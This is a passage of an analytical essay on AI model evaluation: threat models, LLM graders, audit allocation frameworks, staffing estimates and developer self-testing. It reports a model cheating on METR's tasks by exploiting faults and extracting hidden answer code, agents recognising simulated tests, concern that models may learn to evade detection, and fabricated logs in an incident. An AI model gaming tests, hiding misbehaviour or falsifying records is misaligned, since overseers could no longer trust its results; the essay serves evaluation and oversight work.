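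### Where judgement enters

Testers first have to choose a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm and how. It determines what counts as a bad answer, and it can vary by place. In the network's second exercise, Canadian testers assessed answers in Cantonese by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that some of the prompts then no longer worked as tests of misuse. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016.

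Testers also choose how much effort to put into elicitation and which tools to build around the model. Some of these choices matter less than one might expect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, in which institutes changed one setting at a time for two openly available models. Rewording the prompts or removing a tool had no significant effect on success across the benchmarks. Without the tool for running Python code, the agents often ran the code from the command line instead, though on one benchmark they used at least 13 times as much text. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and the institutes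 tried only two alternative prompts.

The stopping point is when a tester gives up on a task. Doubling the text allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. But in one set of 79 hacking tasks, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. A tester who counts a task as solved after one success will therefore rate a model as much more capable than a tester who averages the attempts. For some threats the first method is more suitable, because an attacker who can try ten times without being caught needs only one success.

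The scoring rule must specify how to count failures unrelated to danger. In the exercise's tests on fraud and leaks of private information, an agent failed a harmless task if it refused to help or could not operate its tools. Agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so the "safety" score partly measured competence. Incompetence could also make a model look safer. Canada's team found that the models often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

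When a test environment is faulty, the tester must similarly decide whether to count the failures, repair the task or drop it. In the hacking tests, an automated search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have got round many of these obstacles. If a model cheats, the tester faces the same decision about its successes.

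After a test is scored, someone has to judge what the score implies outside the test. No standard procedure connects a success rate on simulated hacking tasks to the chance that a criminal will break into a hospital's computers.

### Four hard cases

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on programming tasks, and the result depended on how it counted cheating. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often exploited faults in the test or broke its rules. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours.

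Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR's usual rule is clear, and another team could apply it and get a similar figure. It is harder to judge whether the rule still suits its purpose when a model cheats this often. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a skill, but not the one being tested. Discarding the cheating attempts, an apparent compromise, left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

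METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems and did not meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. A contractor could have run the tasks and calculated all three figures, but choosing between them, or deciding to trust none, required judgement about what the model's behaviour meant.

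ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave OpenAI's model two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

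The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because other models are tested under the same conditions. This is reasonable for ranking models, but the higher score would be more useful for assessing a dangerous ability, since a malicious user would not choose the weaker harness. Even if laboratories using the same harness got similar scores, the choice of harness would still change the result by 37 points. A rule that specified only "score on ARC-AGI-3" would leave that choice to whoever ran the test.

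SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A program marks a model's solution by running tests on it, so two laboratories that submit the same code should get the same mark, but that mark can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is roughly one in six of the whole set. The 138 were not a random sample, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the other problems.

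In ISO's terms, this is a problem of trueness (how close the average result is to an accepted reference value) rather than precision. More laboratories could have run SWE-bench and agreed perfectly while all marking correct code as wrong. The mistake was in the design, and someone had to read the problems and the tests to find it. The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models, another fault that careful reruns would reproduce. Good agreement between testers is therefore a reason to delegate running a test, but it is not enough to show that the test is worth running.

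In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the planned comparison found no significant effect of chatbots on completion of the core sequence of tasks. A later analysis estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate was uncertain.

Any competent statistician with the data and the code should be able to reproduce both results. The results conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. If the feared attacker works alone and must complete every step, the core sequence is the better guide. If several people could divide the work, help with individual tasks matters more. The choice between them depends on the threat model, which cannot be determined from the data.

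Registering the analysis before the trial begins removes one kind of discretion, because nobody can then pick the calculation whose answer they prefer. In its pilot, the network discussed doing the same for AI tests. Registration is also why the planned result deserves more weight as a test of a hypothesis, although the later estimate may be more useful to someone planning for harm. Nobody can yet estimate s_L for a trial like this, because another laboratory would have to repeat it with other novices, who might be better or worse at using chatbots.

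### Automated graders

Reading thousands of long transcripts is slow, so testers often use another language model to score them. The scoring still requires judgement about what counts as harmful, even though it looks routine because one model applies the same instructions to every answer. The people who chose that model may not know how it makes this judgement.

In the second exercise, Vij and colleagues compared an automated grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers in ten languages. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The grader accepted the model's answer because it was factual and contained a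 warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

The graders disagreed with people more often in the third exercise, in which they had to follow everything an agent did. Seah and colleagues found that one grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second on 23% to 41%. Both were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The weaker grader's developer claimed support only for English. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the increase may not be due to agents alone. Unlike in the earlier exercise, the testers also kept the graders' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers, so the earlier figures may understate the disagreement.

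Human reviewers are not a perfect reference either. Those in the third exercise disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave doubtful cases a pass or a fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess. But several of the graders' errors were clear. The graders classed one task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money from stolen accounts. In another case, a grader noted that the agent had begun the task but still recorded it as an outright refusal.

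The graders were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, so relying on them alone would make most models look safer. A fixed correction would not solve this, because the errors varied by language and grader. In Mandarin, both graders were stricter than the reviewers. In Farsi, on tasks about private information, one grader's mistakes were mostly lenient, while the other's were more often strict.

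A grader may also give different verdicts on the same item. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's answers as consistent as possible. *Beyond Leaderboards* deliberately omits the figures from its first test runs, because readers tend to take any figure in a report as a statement about the model. Repeating the grading can average out this inconsistency, but it cannot remove a bias that the grader has every time. If all laboratories use the same grader, they will share its bias, and s_L will look small despite it.

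Using an automated grader is a form of delegation, and often a hidden one. The company that trained the grader sets part of the scoring standard, but it has no responsibility for the evaluation and may change the standard when it updates the model. Vij and colleagues at least chose a grader unrelated to the models under test, to avoid favouritism. They selected it by weighing cost against performance after small initial checks.

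Writing the grader's instructions also involves decisions. In the third exercise, the first version listed only ways to fail, and some successful outcomes were flagged as failures, so the testers rewrote it to define passes as well. France's team noticed that the instructions asked the grader to decide whether each task was malicious or harmless, which the testers already knew. This unnecessary question allowed mistakes like the one about the stolen accounts, so the team wrote a version without it.

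Adan and colleagues note that the graders performed worst in languages whose speakers had little or no control over the choice of grader. No Indian institute took part in the exercise, for example, although it covered Telugu and Hindi. The records do not show that this lack of control caused the errors, but the people best placed to spot them could not change the grader. A client can reduce the risk by having fluent speakers grade a sample in every language, without seeing the automated verdicts, before relying on those verdicts for the rest.

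### How the boundary moves

Work can be more or less routine, and one evaluation can contain steps at both ends of the scale. Another team could operate the software that ran METR's tasks, but an expert had to decide how to treat cheating. Labelling a whole evaluation "routine" or "judgement-laden" would assign some of its steps to the wrong people.

Standardisation can make a step more routine. For the cybersecurity tests in its second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the prompts in advance and used a common software tool, Inspect. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with faster review and more robust results than in the pilot. Standardisation was less successful with grading. Reviewers working in a single language still found the criteria open to interpretation, even with detailed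 guides and long discussions.

Testers can also agree on a score that understates what a model can do. If all three institutes in the pilot had used Britain's simple SQuAD2.0 prompt, their scores would probably have clustered near 73, and the results would not have shown that the same model could reach 82.7. Whoever wrote the procedure would still have to make the judgement about effort, and revisit it as models and prompting methods changed.

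Models can skew a test's results in the other direction by recognising that it is a test. In the third exercise, an agent had to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It complied, but described the task as an exercise and urged responsible use of such simulations. The testers counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. They caused some of this by using unrealistic tools, and better tools would help.

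METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

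Every laboratory could then get the same clean score on a refusal test, but the result would be harder to interpret because someone would still have to judge whether the model was safe or had noticed that it was being tested.

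## Proposed rules for deciding who does which task

Who should do each step of an evaluation depends on more than whether the step is routine. A routine test may involve secrets that a contractor should not see, and an assessment that needs judgement may concern a risk too small to justify an official's time. Two related proposals from researchers in and around Oxford take these factors into account. Stein and colleagues mainly consider who should run tests and judge the results, while Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider who should write the tests.

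### Three steps drawn from nine industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine systems of oversight. Eight are American and cover the certification of civil aircraft, the approval of medical software, the authorisation of radio devices, the audit of listed companies' accounts, the rating of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The other is the EU's supervision of large online platforms. In nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, medical software and online platforms, public bodies help with all three stages of an audit, which are developing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, the regulator also authorises private people to do some of this work. With defence contractors, public bodies take part in two of the stages. In the other four industries, they mostly set standards and leave the auditing to private firms.

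Public bodies tended to do more where the audit was more "critical". An audit is critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, if the risks are uncertain, if checking the company's claims is costly, or if the auditor has to handle sensitive information. Public bodies also did more in industries with a few large firms, which a government can inspect more easily than thousands of small ones. Stein and colleagues used these patterns to derive three steps for deciding who should audit AI.

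The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. A public body should run a critical audit itself or appoint private auditors to do it. A company may choose its own auditor only if experts understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure.

The second rule is to ask who has the staff, skills and access that the audit needs, or could acquire them efficiently. If there are many audits and none requires sensitive information, private firms can do them. If the work needs rare skills, a government can train its own specialists, but this takes time.

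The last step assigns the work to a public body, a private auditor appointed by the government, an auditor selected by the company, or the company's own staff. A government-appointed auditor brings specialist skills and wins its next appointment by doing good work, but appointing it takes time. An auditor selected by the company is quicker to hire but may be lenient to keep the client. These types are idealised, and in practice many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting services.

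A public body is better suited to checking cybersecurity at nuclear plants. An accident could be catastrophic and the details of a plant's defences are secret, so independence matters a great deal. There are also few operators, so even a slow-moving public body can keep up with the work. By contrast, most radio devices pose little danger to outsiders, and there are far too many kinds for officials to check each one, so private bodies check them under government supervision.

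### The resulting allocation for AI

Stein and colleagues apply the steps to five kinds of AI audit. They leave out audits of finished products built on a model.

| Audit | What it examines | Skills and access it needs | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the company manages risk, quality and data | Compliance auditors with access to documents | Private auditors under public oversight |
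| Security | Protection of the model and data against intruders | Security professionals who can inspect systems | Private auditors under public oversight, except where the findings would be dangerous to disclose |
| Benchmarks | Scores on fixed tasks | Machine-learning engineers with black-box access | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Adversarial tests | Whether a determined expert can draw out dangerous behaviour | Experts in the danger and in AI, often with grey- or white-box access | Public bodies and experts they appoint, for critical risks |
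| Wider impact | Effects on users and society, including uplift studies | Social scientists with usage data or trial participants | Public bodies at every stage, with help from the developer |

The case for direct public involvement is clearest when a test concerns a critical risk such as a threat to national security, requires grey- or white-box access, and involves sensitive information. A joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer could then run the test. For the private audits, the public body would accredit auditors, set quality standards and penalise auditors who fail to meet them. Any party might help develop methods, and the developer would help collect evidence in every case. The allocation for wider impact comes from the summary chart because the written recommendations concentrate on the other four kinds.

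*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives some support for treating security differently from tests of the model. Companies already widely buy security certifications and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. But the groups that specialise in evaluating the safety of the most advanced models probably have only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

The division of work can also change over time. In aviation, medical devices and several kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information. They could then write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over work that officials had done. Stein and colleagues doubt that private firms would spread such knowledge on their own, citing oil companies' research on climate change and the information that financial auditors withheld in the Enron scandal.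 If they are right, a government that delegates adversarial testing too early may never learn enough to supervise it.

### Who should write the tests

Writing a test takes so much judgement that it should have its own rules, but it is hard to separate from the other stages. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be unable to interpret a test's result without knowing how the test was developed. If the test uses prompts tailored to one model, writing the test can also require as much access to that model as running it.

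Thurnherr and colleagues describe four arrangements. A public body can write the tests itself, which protects secrets and independence but is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators develop. It can write them jointly with hired experts, which adds specialist skill but requires more coordination. Public bodies or AI companies can give grants to third parties that work independently, which encourages experiments and lets several groups check one another's results, but officials know less about how each group made its test. Finally, the developer can write the tests, voluntarily or because the law requires it. This is cheap and uses the developer's expertise, but the developer has an interest in tests that make its model look safe.

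The choice between them depends on eight criteria, although the memo's summary gives the number as nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise the subject demands, the need for classified information, the urgency of the test, and how strongly the test writer's incentives should favour preventing the harm. If the danger is near and no good test exists, whoever can write one fastest should do so. The need for security clearances is easy to overestimate. For instance, a test of how well a model solves common laboratory problems can help measure biological risk without using classified information.

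The other four criteria are how much access to the model the method requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works. The access test writers need depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If anyone will be able to download and retrain it, the people writing tests for misuse need to be able to retrain it too. It may sometimes be wise to test a closed model the same way, because thieves could steal its weights.

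To apply the criteria, a decision-maker first identifies the parties capable of writing the test, meaning those with the skills, clearances, access and money. The suitable party among them is the one that would produce a working test most quickly and efficiently while being independent enough for a risk of that size. If that party's interests conflict with the public's, the decision-maker must also consider whether officials would notice a defective test, and how soon. A developer with an obvious conflict of interest may therefore still be suitable, as long as others can check its work.

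### Three worked examples

In their first example, Thurnherr and colleagues consider a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The testers effectively have white-box access and try hard to elicit the model's abilities. Writing the test takes rare skills and perhaps classified information, and a mistake could have terrible consequences, so a public body should write it in-house with help from the government's own weapons experts. Few private groups would qualify at the "capable" stage, which leaves little need to settle the harder question of who is suitable.

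Their second example is a human uplift study on biological weapons that involves only unclassified information. The scale of harm is again high, and the ways a model might help are numerous and uncertain. But outsiders can write the test because it requires no clearance, and it requires deep access only if the developer plans an open release. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to write some tests that others can verify.

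Active Site's trial came close to this arrangement, and it suggests that Thurnherr and colleagues underestimate what such a study takes. They assume the cost would be relatively low because the work involves no lengthy technical process. But Active Site needed a laboratory and 153 participants, and its trial was still too small to give a clear answer. Active Site also needed models without their safety classifiers, which ordinary customers cannot get. A grant would therefore have to cover a much larger trial, and the public body might have to negotiate access to the models for the evaluator. Thurnherr and colleagues propose such negotiation elsewhere in their memo, so that third parties depend less on the companies they test.

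The third example is a black-box test of whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. People inside and outside government have the relevant expertise, most of the necessary information is unclassified, and the test writers do not need to see inside the model. The potential harm is large, the threats are uncertain, and there are few standard procedures. As with uplift studies, the recommendation is to give grants to several third parties, possibly while also legally requiring developers to write verifiable tests.

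### The cyber test under both sets of rules

Suppose a law requires someone to find out whether a new model, used through its ordinary interface, can break into well-defended computer networks. Under the rules of Thurnherr and colleagues, third parties and the developer would write the tests. It is less clear who should run them under the three steps. The potential harm, the uncertain threats and the lack of a standard procedure make the audit critical, and criminals might learn from the results which attacks work. These concerns rule out an auditor chosen by the developer and favour a public body or its appointees. Stein and colleagues do suggest leaving some black-box tests to a private market, but their example is benchmarks, which are far more standardised than attempts to bring out a model's hacking skills. The audit's criticality should therefore outweigh the fact that it is black-box.

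The two answers can be compatible because they concern different stages. Outside groups and the developer could write tests, and officials or their appointees could choose among them, run them and judge the results. The rules conflict only if the developer, or an auditor it has selected, both writes and runs the test. Thurnherr and colleagues would accept the developer's test if officials could verify it, but under the three steps somebody more independent should collect and judge the evidence. The stricter rule seems right. A developer that writes the tasks can also train its model on them, deliberately or not, and an official who only reads the test's documentation may not notice. Running some tasks that the developer has never seen would be a better check.

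Executive Order 14409 makes the federal hacking tests classified, which is more secrecy than Thurnherr and colleagues would think most cyber tests need. Secrecy is easier to justify for a test that uses a weakness known only to the government than for one built from published techniques.

Neither framework covers the harm that a test itself might do, such as the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator could have the right skills, a good price and no conflict of interest, and still be unable to stop the model from reaching other people's computers. The criteria for a capable party should include the ability to contain the model. If a public body funds many small groups to test dangerous agents, it also has to check that each group, or the developer whose servers the group uses, can contain them.

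### The evidence behind the rules

The nine cases show an association between criticality and public involvement, but they do not show that the arrangements work. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness or establish a causal link. Instead they assume, following the economist Ménard, that governance is largely effective when the overseer's characteristics fit the industry's conditions. They also acknowledge that history and politics shaped each system, so a government may do an audit simply because it has always done so.

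Private agencies do most of the rating of securities, and they gave high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. The low score for potential harm appears to justify leaving this work to them, but that score is based on a different event, a technological failure at an important retail bank. A rule drawn from existing practice can reproduce its mistakes, especially when the measure of harm misses the relevant danger.

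The other measures are also rough. Stein and colleagues score each industry low, medium or high (one, two or three points) on seven factors. They estimate uncertainty from the length of international standards and the share still in preparation, the rarity of skills from salaries, and public concern from the number of Google News results. For potential harm they use the British government's National Risk Register, although eight of the nine cases are American. The register lists no event for accounting or radio devices, so they score both as low.

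Some scores are hard to reconcile. The event chosen for medical software is an accident with dangerous goods, and the one for online platforms is public disorder. Both have "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1% to 5%, yet medical software scores high for potential harm and online platforms score low. If medical software also scored low, its average would fall from 2.29 to 2.0, the same as online platforms. The main argument explains the private auditing of radio devices partly by the low sensitivity of the information, but the appendix rates that information as highly sensitive because export controls apply to it. Corrections like these might not change the general pattern, but with only nine cases, a few scores could affect it.

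AI's average score across the seven factors ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated one believes the industry to be. AI could therefore belong near lightly supervised industries such as the rating of securities (1.5) or above the most tightly supervised one, nuclear cybersecurity (2.66). Stein and colleagues call the criticality of advanced AI "unclear" and recommend direct public testing to policymakers who agree with their assessment of the risks. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are remote could follow the same three steps and favor a private market instead. The method is still useful to that person because it shows which belief about risk would have to change for them to reach a different conclusion.

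In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) would apply such rules to the use of a model as well as to the model itself. They cite the earlier work on conflicts of interest, but argue that the need for an independent evaluator depends on where and how the system is used. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need an outside check. Their proposed criteria include how severe and reversible the harm is, how much the system does by itself, whether people can contest its decisions, and whether existing regulators can already assess it. Sometimes the developer's own tests would be enough. They add that lawmakers should set these criteria, and that evaluators should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation.

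This argument, like Depp's objection to a single certificate for every use, is weaker for dangers such as an AI helping someone make a pathogen. A regulator could therefore apply the three steps to dangerous abilities and the criteria of Kalkar and colleagues to hiring, lending or medical advice.

Thurnherr and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their criteria. Many of these depend on questions that researchers have not studied enough, such as how large each risk is, and the answers will vary by country and change as AI improves. They do not intend the framework as a detailed algorithm, and it gives the criteria no weights. If a developer could write an urgent test in a month and an independent group would need a year, whoever uses it has to decide whether independence justifies the eleven-month delay.

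Agreement between the two frameworks is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Stein, Trager and Oueslati worked on both, and the later memo adapts the earlier framework. The memo's other authors include staff of the British institute and of two organisations that could receive the kind of grant it recommends, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Their jobs also gave them relevant experience, and the memo notes that not every author agrees with every point. Nobody has yet tested either framework by comparing evaluations that followed its rules with evaluations that did not.

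### How many officials it would take

In 2024 Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for a public body to run critical tests itself. The August 2025 revision of their paper, retitled *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, repeats the estimate.

The calculation divides the number of officials who audit an industry by the industry's revenue, then multiplies by the size of the American generative AI industry, $25 billion in 2024. Aviation had about 1,822 such officials for $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion, which implies roughly 600 to 900 officials for AI. The same method gives 100 to 200 using medical devices and 1,250 to 2,000 using nuclear cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues often had to guess how many people in an agency did auditing, for example by dividing its staff evenly among its listed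 duties. For accounting, they counted two officials who handle the appointments and budget of the separate body that inspects auditors, but none of that body's inspectors. The nuclear figure also depends on a very small market, with revenue of $0.36 billion according to the appendix. That revenue would imply 2,500 staff for AI, which is more than the range given.

The industry has since outgrown the $25 billion figure. Anthropic alone reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reported that it was $6 billion in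 2024.

Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter sales by four and adding OpenAI's figure gives about $118 billion a year, 4.7 times the original base. The estimate based on medical devices would then rise to about 500 to 900 officials, and the aviation-based estimate to about 2,800 to 4,200. These are illustrations at best, since the new figures include sales outside the United States and leave out every other company.

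These figures mainly show that revenue is a poor guide to how much testing is needed. Earlier reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion, apparently because they counted its partnerships differently. Under the aviation ratio, that difference would add more than 500 officials for the same number of models. Stein and colleagues themselves warn that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits.

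Their other estimate is based on the work required, not on revenue. They asked 11 experts from AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profit groups what a thorough audit of one model would require within one to three years if the risks proved critical. Automated benchmarks would take one to three people for a week. Four other kinds of work would each take 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks by subject experts, elicitation with special tools, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Judging the evidence would take 3 to 20 people for a month, and managing the project would take 2 to 5.

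Together the month-long tasks take between 45 and 425 person-months per model, so a public body that did all of them for twelve models a year would need 45 to 425 full-time staff. Adding up the ends of the ranges exaggerates the spread, and the experts stressed how uncertain their figures were. Still, it is plausible that the body would need hundreds of staff, which would mean recruiting about as many people as *Frontier AI Auditing* counts in the whole specialised field.

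By the same estimates, judging the evidence for those twelve models would take only 3 to 20 full-time people. The European Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, could not run all the tests itself, but it might be able to judge the evidence and repeat a sample of the tests.

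## Testing by the developer or operator itself

A public body with only enough staff to judge the evidence and repeat a sample of the tests must let someone else run the rest. The developer is the obvious candidate because it already tests its own models before release. Its results may well be accurate, but outsiders have good reason to rely on them only if they can find out how the developer produced them.

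### The case for self-testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) states the industry's position that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. The Forum has an interest in defending its member companies' role, but its main reason, that internal teams know their systems and how they built them, is a good one. An engineer who worked on the training data may recognise a benchmark question the model has already seen, and a colleague who trained the model to use a new tool knows where to look for dangerous uses of that tool.

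The developer can also test earlier than anyone else. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer can evaluate versions saved along the way, before its own staff use the finished model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how each company will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework scheduled evaluations based on both fixed intervals and growth in computing power. The Korean company Naver planned an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. An outsider would not know that a model still in training had reached such a trigger unless the developer reported it.

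Internal testing is also usually faster and cheaper. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outsider repeating a test may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The internal team already has these, and it is not limited to the few days that outsiders sometimes get.

Security is a weaker argument for keeping tests in-house than it first appears. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count does not show that outsiders are a greater danger than employees, who also leak secrets. Banks and cloud providers routinely let private firms review their security. They limit the danger by vetting the reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping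 sensitive papers in a supervised room, and an AI developer could do the same.

### The case against

A developer loses money when a bad result delays a launch. It also chooses the tasks, how much effort to put in, when to stop and what to publish, so its financial interest can influence the result without anyone falsifying a number. Suppose a developer builds four set-ups for the same test of an AI agent, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If only one does and the developer publishes only that result, the published figure is genuine but misleading. The staff may even believe that the other three results came from faults in the set-up, which they then fixed.

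Developers also have reasons to be careful, since an accident could ruin their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 cautiously, for example, but the public knows about the doubt behind this caution only because Anthropic disclosed it. If another developer resolved a similar doubt in its own favour and left it out of the system card, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

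A developer may also control what outsiders report. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they examined had committed to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

### What an operator can test

The operator is often a different company from the developer, and it knows things about the system's use that the developer does not. Suppose a hospital in Toronto connects a chatbot, built on another company's model, to its appointment line. The hospital can test the chatbot on questions its Farsi-speaking patients actually ask, and check whether it works with the hospital's booking software and whether nurses question its advice or simply pass it on. The developer's English tests would be a poor substitute, since the international network found that models can behave differently in Farsi.

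An operator can also create a risk that was not in the system it bought. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends to deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system, a limited permission to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It does so on the grounds that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias. However, the law puts the company selling a high-risk system in charge of trials in real conditions before the system goes on sale, which it may run alone or with deployers.

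Operators are particularly well placed to monitor AI systems after deployment, because they receive the complaints and see the unexpected uses. Developers have planned little of this work. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release, nine scored 10% or less. But each operator sees only its own users. If a fault affects one patient a month in each of 300 hospitals, every hospital may mistake it for bad luck, so operators have to report incidents to someone who can combine the reports.

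Without the developer's help, an operator usually cannot find out what the underlying model can do. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the hospital cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The hospital cannot switch off the filter, study the model's internal workings or search the training data for test questions. The developer may also change the model behind the interface, so that the hospital's earlier results no longer describe the system it uses. An operator that has downloaded an open model can retrain and inspect it, but may still know little about the training data.

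Operators also have a stake in the result, since the hospital may have signed a contract and dismissed its telephone staff. Their tests therefore need controls too, though a local language test usually needs lighter ones than a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons.

### Controls that make self-testing usable

A developer can give up some of its discretion by writing a protocol before a test begins and depositing a copy with an outsider. The protocol can name the model version, tasks, tools, number of attempts, stopping point, scoring rule and pass mark. In the four set-ups example, the developer would have to choose one in advance, and the chance of a wrong pass would return to 20%. It could still run the other three, but readers would know which result it had planned to rely on.

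Active Site's late change to its pass mark was defensible because the team made it blind and disclosed it. Since no protocol anticipates everything, a good one should say who may approve such a change and require a dated record of the reason.

A witness is an outsider who watches the test, in person or remotely. The witness can confirm that the developer tested the named version, followed the protocol and counted every run. Witnessing a test takes far less time and access than running it independently. But a witness who watches only the official run will not know about rehearsals, and one without technical knowledge may not notice a departure from the protocol.

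Complete logs let other people check the work later. The three institutes in the network's pilot used logs this way when their mathematics scores differed. The model should not have access to the system that records a test, and someone outside the test team should hold a copy of the logs, to guard against fabricated records like those in the Hugging Face transcripts.

Replication means running a test again. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors more often repeat selected tests than a whole set, choosing those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time because a small error matters most near the threshold. The Forum reports that replication often uncovers coding errors, biased scoring or a model's sensitivity to slight changes in the prompt.

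However, replication does not expose design flaws, such as the faulty problems in SWE-bench. To find these flaws, a reviewer has to ask whether the test measures the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only the ability to solve puzzles. Such a review will not catch mistakes that appear only when the software runs, so an important result needs both replication and a design review.

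Developers have promised few of these checks. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest for third-party replication of capability tests, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, and both companies left such replication to their own discretion. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its test protocols. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for third-party replication of safeguard tests.

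The scores depend on SaferAI's judgement of the wording, and the criteria come largely from an earlier proposal by some of the same people. The scores also measure what companies promised in writing in 2025, and companies sometimes do more. Several, for example, let outside groups test their models. But a company can drop a practice it never promised, and it may be most tempted to do so when it expects a bad result.

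### Third-party compliance reviews

An outsider can check whether the developer followed its own safety framework instead of repeating the tests. In a proposal led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Homewood and colleagues call this a third-party compliance review. A separate adequacy review assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

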